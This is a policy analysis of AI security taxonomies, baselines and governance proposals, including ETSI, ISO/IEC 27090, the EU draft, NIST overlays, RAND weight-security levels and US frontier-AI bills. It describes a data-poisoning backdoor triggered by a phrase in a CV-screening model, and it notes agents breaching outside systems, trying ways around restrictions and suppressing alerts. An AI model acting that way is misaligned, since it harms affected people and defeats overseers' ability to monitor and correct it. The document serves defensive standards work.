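For example, OpenCRE has a topic for poisoning the data used to train a model, to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task), or to add to what it reads when someone uses it. The topic links to OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS and a section of an ETSI document, according to the references in OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*. The table also includes Cisco's framework for comparison.

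| Document | Entry | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning | Data and the model itself |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data | Training data |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Section 3.1.1, Data poisoning | Training data and material added to a prompt |
| Cisco | AITech-6.1, Training Data Poisoning | Variants include poisoned knowledge bases and corrupted training feedback |

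Suppose an analyst finds that someone planted web pages in a CV-screening model's training data, so that the model favours any applicant who uses an obscure phrase. The analyst records the attack under ATLAS's AML.T0020, follows the link to the OpenCRE topic, and from there reaches the AI Exchange's advice on what to do.

One suggestion is to add more clean data to outweigh the poisoned examples. Another is to split the training data at random, train a model on each part and ignore any model whose answers differ from the rest. This works less well when more of the data is poisoned. The AI Exchange also warns that this type of poisoning is hard to find, because testers mostly use normal inputs and the model misbehaves only when the input contains the phrase. The analyst has therefore used a name from one document to find practical help in another.

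The links don't settle what counts as data poisoning, though. If an intruder alters the reference documents that a hospital chatbot consults, the AI Exchange would call that data poisoning even if the training data is untouched. Judging by its name, the ATLAS entry wouldn't cover this attack. If an intruder changes the model's weights directly, the attack fits OWASP's LLM05, but the AI Exchange calls it model poisoning and describes it separately from data poisoning. An agency that added up "data poisoning" incidents from all these sources would be combining different kinds of attack.

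Two analysts at the same company could also use Cisco's taxonomy correctly and file the same attack in different places. If a supplier sells a developer a doctored dataset, one analyst could choose "training data poisoning", which Cisco places under "feedback loop manipulation", while the other could choose "corrupted third-party data", which is under sabotage. Cisco also lists training data poisoning as a supply chain threat.

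Old references can also mislead people. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* records data and model poisoning as LLM04 in OWASP's 2025 list, but it is LLM05 in the 2026 list. If a contract requires protection against "LLM04" without giving a year, a supplier that checks the current list will prepare for a different risk. OWASP includes the year in its identifiers, which prevents this mistake if people copy the whole identifier.

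### MOSAIC

MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) tries to reduce such differences before guidance is final. It began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, Virginia, which the OWASP AI Exchange convened with the SANS Institute. *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), lists eight charter members: CIS, NIST, CoSAI, the SANS Institute, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and two OWASP projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project.

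According to CIS, the group aims to create common definitions, align existing guidance, publish best practices and help organisations use them. One of the first tasks was to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, according to the SANS Institute. The members also planned to describe their projects in a common format and share their plans. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* lists agent identity as the first technical topic, with NIST leading the discussion. This is a practical place to start because logs need to show which agent took an action. The group also intends to build on OpenCRE and align its work with the ISO and IEC committee on AI, according to MOSAIC's *News & announcements*.

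MOSAIC has few rules. Its *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* explains that members stay fully independent, prefer light coordination to new committees, and use the code-sharing site GitHub as their common platform. Any mature project working seriously on AI security can join. These terms made it easy for eight organisations to agree in one afternoon, but they also mean no member has to change its own guidance.

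Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange and led the meeting, described the plan to OWASP's board two weeks later in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026). He called MOSAIC a coordination platform and "not a collective", although SANS had announced it as a "collective collaboration" and CIS would later call it a coalition. He thought that in the best case many organisations would speak with "one voice", and that in the worst case MOSAIC would be a map of a few initiatives and some issues to align on, which he would still consider a good result.

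He also asked the board to speed up approval of the GitHub project, because he didn't want other members to start rival ones. He called it "OWASP's window of opportunity". Even organisations trying to reduce duplication have some interest in hosting the result themselves.

MOSAIC had produced little by June 2026. When the group formed, the AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE, but the AI Exchange had developed it, so it doesn't show what the members can produce together. The roadmap still listed the common definitions as in progress and set a target of 1 August for a charter, which would turn personal commitments into institutional ones. OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the project's GitHub page, listed no releases, although a group that writes documents may not use that feature. Two months was too short to judge the project. It is unclear whether the members finished the charter on time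 or have since agreed on the definitions.

The charter members don't include some important organisations: MITRE, ETSI, ISO and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Without MITRE and ETSI, the members can't align all the data poisoning entries in OpenCRE. A representative of the ITU, a UN agency, attended the first meeting, but the ITU isn't a charter member either. NIST is the only government body among the eight charter members.

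AI developers such as Anthropic and Amazon are represented only indirectly, through CoSAI. Hospitals, benefits agencies and other deployers have no direct representation. The eight members also overlap, because OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance had already joined CoSAI's technical steering committee (CoSAI, 2025).

A voluntary group such as MOSAIC can publish a better definition of "incident", but it can't change the definition in the EU AI Act or make a supplier use the new one in a contract. It has no power to make a company disclose an attack or to check whether a member has adopted an agreed term. If NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance define "risk" differently, MOSAIC can record the disagreement and encourage them to resolve it.

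It may have more influence through the people involved. Van der Veer is also a co-editor of the planned EU security standard for high-risk AI and one of OpenCRE's founders. According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange contributed 70 pages to the EU draft and another 70 to the international standard ISO/IEC 27090. People who draft several documents can use the same terms from the start, which is better than matching them later. But much of the coordination then depends on a small group's time and opinions.

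### Choosing between the two strategies

A single taxonomy works best where one organisation can decide what everybody uses. A large company could have all its teams report attacks in Cisco's terms, and an agency could require those terms in a contract. For the whole field to use one taxonomy, MITRE, OWASP and NIST would have to give up vocabularies that their users have already built into tools and policies. They have little reason to do this for a scheme that one company controls.

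Without their agreement, a new taxonomy becomes one more document to match with the others. This has already started to happen to Cisco's framework. A Reddit user, Typical-Look-1331, announced an *Open-source AI security risk register* and listed Cisco's framework among the documents it maps to, alongside ATLAS, two OWASP lists and two NIST publications. One register is only a small sign of how people use the framework, but this one uses it alongside the older documents rather than in place of them.

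Projects that link vocabularies can multiply too. In addition to OpenCRE, OWASP's crosswalk and NIST's programme, there is SecID, a Cloud Security Alliance registry that covers more than 700 sets of security identifiers. SecID helps people find an entry but doesn't record how entries relate, so it could work alongside OpenCRE, though users still have to learn which tool does what.

The two strategies also depend on each other. A hub needs defined topics, which amount to a small taxonomy. A new taxonomy needs links to older documents to attract users, and Chang and colleagues have started to relate theirs to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. A hub requires less agreement, because people only have to agree that two passages are about the same topic rather than adopt the same categories and definitions.

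For most purposes, a hub that links the existing vocabularies is the better choice, because existing users have to change little and the hub's maintainers can correct a bad link without waiting for a standards body. Each link should record the edition of both documents, the date, who made the match and how close it is. Such links are enough for an engineer looking for advice on data poisoning, but when a reporting deadline depends on a word such as "incident", the parties need one definition in the contract or law, even if they use different vocabularies for everything else.

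Researchers could test both strategies by having analysts from several organisations classify the same incidents, first with their own vocabularies, then with Cisco's taxonomy and then with a hub. The researchers would measure how often the analysts agreed and how long they took. The incidents could come from OWASP's crosswalk project, which had a collection of 50 in April 2026. The sample should include some cases with no attacker, because the existing vocabularies are least likely to have a category for them.

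## What common minimum requirements have been proposed?

A baseline is meant to set how much protection a supplier owes an agency. The two can disagree about this even when they agree on what "data poisoning" means. ETSI has finished a baseline, and ISO and IEC published guidance in October 2026. The EU's standards bodies and NIST are still drafting theirs. RAND's security levels cover only the protection of model weights, but in more depth.

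### ETSI's baseline

ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government planned from the start to use as the basis for an international standard. ETSI (2025) turned the code into a technical specification that April, with 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions, and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. This was about ten months after the code was published, which is fast for a standard, although Britain had already consulted on the text in 2024. Britain intends to update its code to match the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

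The principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. In the table below, a provision counts as a requirement if it contains "shall", and as a recommendation if it contains only "should". "Operators" refers to ETSI's "system operators", who are roughly the same as deployers.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly applies to | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
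| Design | 2. Design the system for security | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
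| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Not stated, but mostly operators | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
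| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |

Of the 72 provisions in ETSI's baseline, 49 are requirements, but most of the provisions on testing and monitoring are recommendations. For example, developers must test a model before release, but ETSI only recommends that they use independent testers. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is optional. Buyers can make the recommendations mandatory by changing "should" to "shall" in their contracts.

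The baseline also contains little about people who are subject to an AI system's decisions. It recommends that developers and operators support "affected entities" after an incident, but it defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected" by the system. Taken literally, this definition excludes a job applicant whose file a screening agent has leaked. The term is probably meant to cover people who are affected by the system but don't use it, and a contract could define it that way.

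Some requirements are easy to check. For example, developers and operators must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and an assessor can look for it on their websites. Others are much harder to check, such as the requirement that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which sets no maximum success rate for attacks. If David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, no current language model can meet this requirement in full, and each assessor has to decide how much resistance is enough. A companion document, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess a system against the baseline, but it was still in development in January 2026.

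The AI Standards Hub, a British project that helps organisations use AI standards, expects buyers to cite the baseline in procurement and supplier requirements. Buyers would then not need to write their own list of requirements, though two buyers could still accept different evidence of compliance.

### International guidance and the EU standard

ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), was published on 14 October for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to IsecT's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. The advice covers what an attack could do to the organisation, how to detect the attack and how to reduce the damage. An annex matches attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets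 they threaten.

Engineers can use this advice directly, but a government would find it hard to enforce because it is guidance and sets no minimum that suppliers must meet. IsecT also criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insider threats, and for concentrating on attacks that concern the system's owner. The standard would therefore be of limited use in a case like the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents harmed another company.

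The EU's planned standard for high-risk systems will carry more legal weight. After a standard is published, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the AI Act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

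The first AI Act standard to get this status covers quality management, not security. The Commission announced the reference on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A year earlier, CEN and CENELEC were preparing to send that standard out for comment. The security draft went out for comment in May 2026, so at the same pace it would get its reference in about May 2027, several months before the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. A supplier that follows only ETSI's baseline doesn't get the presumption.

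Under CEN-CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a provider describes where and how the system will operate, lists its assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, and selects measures against them. The provider then has to test the system. The draft has clauses on when to repeat tests, how much knowledge to assume the attacker has, red-teaming, and acceptance criteria. Clear acceptance criteria would give an agency a basis for rejecting a system that performs badly, which ETSI's baseline does not provide.

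The draft covers only security problems specific to AI. A buyer would have to specify another standard for conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the underlying servers and network.

The European documents also define terms differently. CEN-CENELEC's definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data the system retrieves while in use, so it would cover an intruder altering the reference documents that a hospital chatbot consults. ETSI's definition mentions only training datasets. The draft also uses "control" for a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, not for one that prevents or detects it, whereas an auditor would call all of these controls. A contract that cites both documents should specify whose definitions apply.

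### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is adapting two of its general cybersecurity documents to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that organisations can use to plan their security work. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The last two go beyond most baselines. For example, an agency that has bought no AI could use the profile to prepare for more convincing phishing emails written with AI.

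The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST reported that participants at a workshop that month discussed whether the profile would stay stable over time and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy. NIST planned to use the discussion in its next draft.

The overlays, which adapt NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses of AI, should be easier to enforce because federal agencies already use the catalogue when they authorise systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays:

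- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

A benefits agency that uses an AI agent to process claims would want the third overlay. If NIST finishes it, different agencies could start from the same list of controls instead of each deciding what to add to the general catalogue. The overlay for developers could also save companies work, because NIST wants to map the catalogue's controls to its existing guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models.

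Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. NIST (2026) planned to turn that outline into two reports. When NIST updated the project's page in October 2026, the main news was the project's new name, and the page still offered only the concept paper and the outline.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes the attacker for each security level by team size, time and budget. The last column gives estimates by Gekker and colleagues.

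| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack | Estimated time to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | – |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | – |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | About a year |
| SL4 | A leading cyber power's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Two to three years |
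| SL5 | A top cyber power's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | At least five years, with government help |

The first two levels amount to good ordinary security. To reach SL3, a developer would need to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and run a programme to detect disloyal staff. SL4 adds measures, such as confidential computing, that protect the weights even while the model is running. SL5 requires networks completely cut off from the outside world and new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it.

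The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been working out detailed requirements for the top level. It makes sense to start before any developer needs SL5, because data centres and specialised chips take years to design and build, and a company can't easily add physical isolation to a building already full of running computers.

RAND's scale doesn't specify which security level each model needs. One proposal to fill that gap is for the US Congress to set hazard levels for AI.

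Industry has proposed voluntary requirements too. The Open Secure AI Alliance published its SAFE guidelines in August 2026, but some large developers had not joined the alliance. An agency that buys from one of these developers can't assume the developer follows the guidelines, and would have to write the ones it wants into the contract.

### How each document would protect model weights

Suppose a developer stores the weights of its best model on encrypted servers. Staff need a password and a security key to log in, and 300 employees have permission to read the weights. A government that relies on the model asks an auditor whether this is secure enough.

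Under ETSI's baseline, developers must put "proportionate protections" in place if their weights could be confidential. An auditor can confirm that a developer encrypts the weights and restricts access to them, but has to judge whether those protections are proportionate. Another provision requires developers to separate their development and tuning environments and give each person only the access they need. If 300 people could read the weights, for example, an auditor could use this provision to ask why they all need to. ETSI has also published a specification for the computers that run and train models, according to CADE's *ETSI publishes security standard for AI computing platforms*. A government could require both the baseline and this specification.

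The EU draft defines model theft more carefully, to include both copying the weights directly and reconstructing a model by sending it many queries. It classifies both as "confidentiality attacks" and has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to them. But a note to the definition describes these attacks as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, which fits repeated queries better than an employee copying a file. Theft using a stolen password might also count as a conventional security problem, which the draft leaves to other standards. The developer could therefore pass an assessment that concentrated on queries without being asked about the 300 employees.

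Security Level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale should stop insiders. A developer that gives 300 people access would have trouble showing that it meets this level, because each of them is a potential insider threat.

| Document | What it asks for | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's baseline | Proportionate protection for confidential weights | Whether protections exist; whether they are proportionate is a judgement |
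| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on detecting and limiting model theft | Whether the developer considered the advice |
| EU draft | Measures and tests against confidentiality attacks | Whether the developer has justified and tested its measures, once the text is final |
| NIST's draft profile | Security outcomes adapted to AI | How far the developer has met the goals it set itself |
| NIST's planned overlays | Controls for system components, including weights | Nothing yet for developers, because NIST hasn't published that overlay |
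| RAND's levels | Protection against a defined attacker | Whether specific measures are in place and whether a comparable red team can break in |

The higher RAND levels are harder to test. A government could fairly test SL3 by paying ten skilled people to spend several months trying to steal the weights, but nobody would spend $1 billion on a practice attack to test SL5. Assessors would instead have to examine the design, test parts of it separately and rely on what intelligence agencies know about foreign states' methods. A certificate for SL5 would therefore depend much more on expert judgement than one for SL3.

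Governments could also require specific measures that an auditor can test directly. One is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights:

minimum time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ maximum outbound rate

For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the outbound connection allows 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy the model in about five and a half hours. At one megabyte per second, it would take about 23 days, which gives the developer far more time to notice. The auditor can test the limit by trying to send a large harmless file. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, so they are practical for at least one large developer.

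The limit doesn't stop someone from compressing the weights, sending them over a second connection or carrying them out on a disk. It also slows some legitimate work, such as moving a model to a new data centre. A government would need to combine it with rules on physical access and on who can change the limit. Still, a requirement of "no more than one megabyte per second" is much less open to dispute than a requirement to be "proportionate".

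### Can a baseline keep up with AI?

A common objection to baselines is that they only suit technology that changes slowly. The blog post *AI security standard 27090* points out that ISO and IEC began work on the standard in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and published it four years later. By then, AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. A government that made such a standard compulsory could end up requiring protection against old attacks while suppliers neglected new ones.

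One approach is to write broad requirements, such as ETSI's rule that developers and operators must analyse threats and manage risks. Such a rule still applies when the threats are different, but compliance is hard to check.

Standards bodies can also keep a general standard as it is and publish the detail separately. ETSI plans a report that applies its principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive requirements where necessary (ETSI, 2026). The announced topics are deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. They don't include agents, which buyers probably need the most help with.

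Assessment can also become more frequent. ETSI (2026) argues that a one-time audit is no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published a method for checking them automatically and continuously. Software could alert an assessor when the number of people with access to the weights rises from 30 to 300, but it would be much worse at judging whether a risk assessment had missed an important threat. Continuous checks therefore work best with specific requirements, which are also the most likely to need revision.

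The objection is more serious for some parts of the baseline than for others. Model weights are files, so restricting who can copy them will be useful whatever the next model can do, but defences against prompt injection are still changing. It would make more sense to set fixed requirements for weights, logs and permissions now, and to base the requirements for prompt injection defences on how well they perform in regularly updated tests.

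### Paperwork and small developers

Baselines can also reward companies for producing documents. Under ETSI's baseline, an operator may use a poorly documented or insecure component if the operator records why, carries out a risk assessment and has measures to reduce the risk. This process is meant to help a company decide whether to look for a safer component, but a careless company could write the justification after making the choice, and an assessor who saw only the file might not be able to tell.

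Some paperwork is valuable, however. Records of data sources help a developer trace a poisoned web page, and a list of assets helps responders learn quickly which systems an intruder could reach. The better response to the objection is to check that the documents match what people do. An assessor could pick ten entries from the asset list and ask staff to find them, or run a practice incident and see whether anyone follows the plan. ETSI requires organisations to test their incident plans, so the assessor can at least ask what went wrong in the last test and what changed afterwards.

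These requirements are harder for small developers to meet than for large ones. Because ETSI counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, two people who fine-tune a free model to sort CVs would have to train themselves in AI security, list their assets, set up a separate development environment, publish a policy on vulnerability reports, and write and test plans for incidents and recovery. A large company already has staff for this work, but a small one could lose weeks it would otherwise spend improving its product.

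People who responded to the British government's consultation wanted more help applying the code, so the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. Sotiropoulos is a security architect who co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. DSIT meant the guide particularly for small and medium-sized firms, and ETSI based its own guide on it. ETSI also acknowledges in its text that some provisions apply less to open-source models, and it lets operators consider cost when they choose controls.

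A guide makes the work easier to understand but doesn't remove it. But small firms already answer customers' security questions, and a shared baseline could let them prepare the evidence once. They would save more than they spend only if enough customers accepted the same evidence. The price of the document also matters. ETSI's baseline is free to download, while DIN charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the EU draft.

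Requirements could also increase with the harm a failure would cause. The two-person firm should still limit what its screening tool can do, keep logs and tell customers about flaws, because a leak would hurt applicants however small the supplier is. It has much less need for expensive protection against theft of its weights, because anyone can download the original model and a thief would gain only the firm's adjustments. That need would be greater if the adjusted model had memorised applicants' personal data.

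## Who should set and enforce a common framework?

A baseline needs somebody with the power to enforce it. Suppose a developer has built a model that can break into most companies' networks and plans to release it next month. ETSI's baseline and RAND's security levels can help an assessor judge how well the developer protects the model, but they don't give anyone the authority to delay the release.

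Five proposals from late 2026 would divide the authority to set and enforce a framework in different ways. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which names no author or sponsor, would have US federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and place examiners inside companies. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October would let the government block a model if it could convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from the same month, would make developers, hosts, deployers and users secure the systems they control. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government tests of the most advanced models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants AI companies to follow existing security practices (McKinney and Python, *EFF’s AI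 Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Whom they bind | Information sharing | State or national law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard levels | NIST, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Developers of the most advanced models; defence contractors | Contractors disclose risks and incidents to the government | No provision |
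| Anthropic's bill | Congress | Evaluators, who need no licence | Developers, where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is at stake | – | Overrides some state laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Governments | Public institutions and independent assessors | Developers, hosts, deployers and users | Lessons from incidents inform new safeguards | Harmonised frameworks |
| Microsoft's framework | Governments, building on industry standards | Developers, outside assessors and government testers | Developers, cloud hosts, platforms and deployers | Compulsory reports of critical incidents; protected sharing of near misses | Compatible rules between countries |
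| EFF's approach | Lawmakers, drawing on established practice | – | Companies that test advanced models | – | – |

### The current American arrangement

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny* (Tarre, 2026) reports a concern that voluntary reviews may leave gaps as AI moves closer to critical infrastructure and company data.

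On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Export controls normally restrict sending technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it, but a company that can't reliably tell which users of an online model are foreign nationals may have to shut everyone out. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

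Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued in October that the result is a licensing system in practice. Its article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, is the source for the events of June. The argument is persuasive because a developer that has watched the government force a competitor to withdraw two models has good reason to seek approval first, whatever the order calls the process. But that developer would have to negotiate without the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that usually come with a formal licence.

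The White House announced its framework for evaluating models but chose not to publish it, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But a benefits agency that buys a reviewed model can't find out what the government tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, similarly argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith".

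In October the White House also announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. By early December the force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The government could learn more from an auditor than from a 30-day review, but how useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they can publish it.

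### Who should write the rules?

The hazard-level proposal would have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies jointly define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. They would model the levels on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which let laboratories handle harmless bacteria on an open bench but require sealed rooms and protective suits for the most dangerous viruses. The AI scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

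This would fill a gap in RAND's levels by letting developers look up how much protection their models need. Government buyers would also benefit, since they now have to interpret each company's own ratings. The security agencies and national laboratories would gain a much larger role in AI.

Six months looks too short, though. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the most important requirements in an earlier OpenAI blueprint, such as tests for severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that didn't yet exist. It added that there was no certified group of assessors to apply them. AI is also harder to grade than a virus, because a model can become more dangerous when a customer connects it to new tools.

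*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* answers doubts about the government's ability mainly by appealing to courage and past successes. A better answer is that the agencies could start with a rough scale and correct it. For example, before agreeing on how to measure loss of control, they could require strong protection for the weights of any model that can break into company networks.

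EFF's approach needs less new science. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urged lawmakers to ground AI security rules in best practice. Two months later, McKinney and Python argued that some of the world's largest technology companies had failed to take basic precautions when they tested advanced AI on systems connected to the internet. The resulting breaches affected Hugging Face and the website of Australia's healthcare system, among others, and developers discovered most of them long afterwards because they had monitored the tests poorly. A law based on best practice might require developers to run hacking tests on a network with no route to the internet and to check the logs the same day.

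Such rules would mainly protect outsiders whose systems an AI might attack. They are also compatible with EFF's support for free speech, because an official can check whether a network is isolated without deciding what a model is allowed to say.

Much ordinary security practice, however, relies on software not trying to get around its restrictions. An agent may try thousands of ways around them, and OpenAI has reported agents that suppressed alerts. But security teams have long had to deal with disloyal employees, and a missing network connection stops an agent as well as a person. EFF's argument is therefore strong for testing, but weaker for the developer in the example, which might follow every established practice and then sell its customers a model that breaks into networks.

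People also disagree about how much influence companies should have over the rules. Microsoft wants governments to build on standards that industry and others are already developing, and to involve industry experts from the start. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other organisations asked Congress to give the government, rather than AI companies, the power to set binding standards.

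The two positions are closer than they sound, because Microsoft would leave governments in charge of requirements, oversight and important decisions. But officials who depend on companies for test methods and staff may find it hard to overrule them. Governments can reduce this risk by hiring their own testers and asking outside researchers to challenge the methods. They can hardly do without industry's help, since developers know the most about how their models work.

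### Who should check, and who can stop a release?

Under the hazard-level proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as Pentagon inspectors work in weapons factories and, similarly, bank supervisors work at large financial institutions. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models while developers were still building the safeguards. They could notice, for example, that 300 employees can read a model's weights before a theft occurs, rather than in an audit afterward.

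Examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see problems the way its staff do. Rotating examiners between companies and having a second team review their conclusions would help. The proposal limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions, but this limit may be hard to apply. Delaying the release of a model that can break into networks, for example, is both a national security decision and a business decision.

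The proposal also doesn't explicitly let the examiners block a release. Its section on consequences covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to test these systems independently and disclose known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability. The proposal states no penalty for a developer that ignores an examiner's advice about a consumer product.

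Microsoft proposes making government testing a legal condition of releasing a "frontier-defining" model, in addition to the developer's own tests and outside assessments. It would also give governments, in advance, the power to respond in steps. They could first ask for more information or tests, then set conditions on the model's deployment and, if necessary, restrict access to computing power. Microsoft wants similar graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research without meaningful human oversight.

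The steps are useful because a government that can only approve or ban a model may hesitate to do either. Microsoft would gain from having its rivals' most powerful models tested. Like any company that sells worldwide, it would also save money if rules let one country accept another's assessment. But if government testers took six months to test each model, developers might keep their best models for internal use, where the release test wouldn't apply. To avoid this, Microsoft proposes investing in testing now and reserving compulsory tests for the few models at the frontier.

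The United States has some of that capacity. Microsoft and other developers have agreed to let CAISI, NIST's AI centre, test their models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The work includes looking for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model, and building shared datasets and methods. The agreements give officials testing experience, but developers can still decline to take part.

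Anthropic's bill would make it harder for the government to stop a model. In effect, only the Commerce Department could do so, and only where $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The department would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

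The threshold is very high for a security law. A developer's model might break into hundreds of companies without any single attack causing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By the time officials could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, people might already have copied the model or built it into other products.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a court hearing, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. But the same history supports its case, because officials who can block a model without giving evidence can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. A law could let the government suspend a release briefly on weaker evidence, but require it to convince a court before extending the suspension.

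Three bills in Congress would give the government more power than Anthropic's draft would. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The other two are a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the three. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as formalizing the administration's current approach, which supports Lawfare's view that licensing already exists in practice.

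### Whom should the rules bind?

OpenAI wants governments to require each of four groups to secure the systems it controls: developers, companies that host and run models, deployers, and users. It also wants governments to give security teams access to advanced AI and to fix old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It argues that defenders have a limited time, which it calls a "defender's window", before strong hacking models become widely available.

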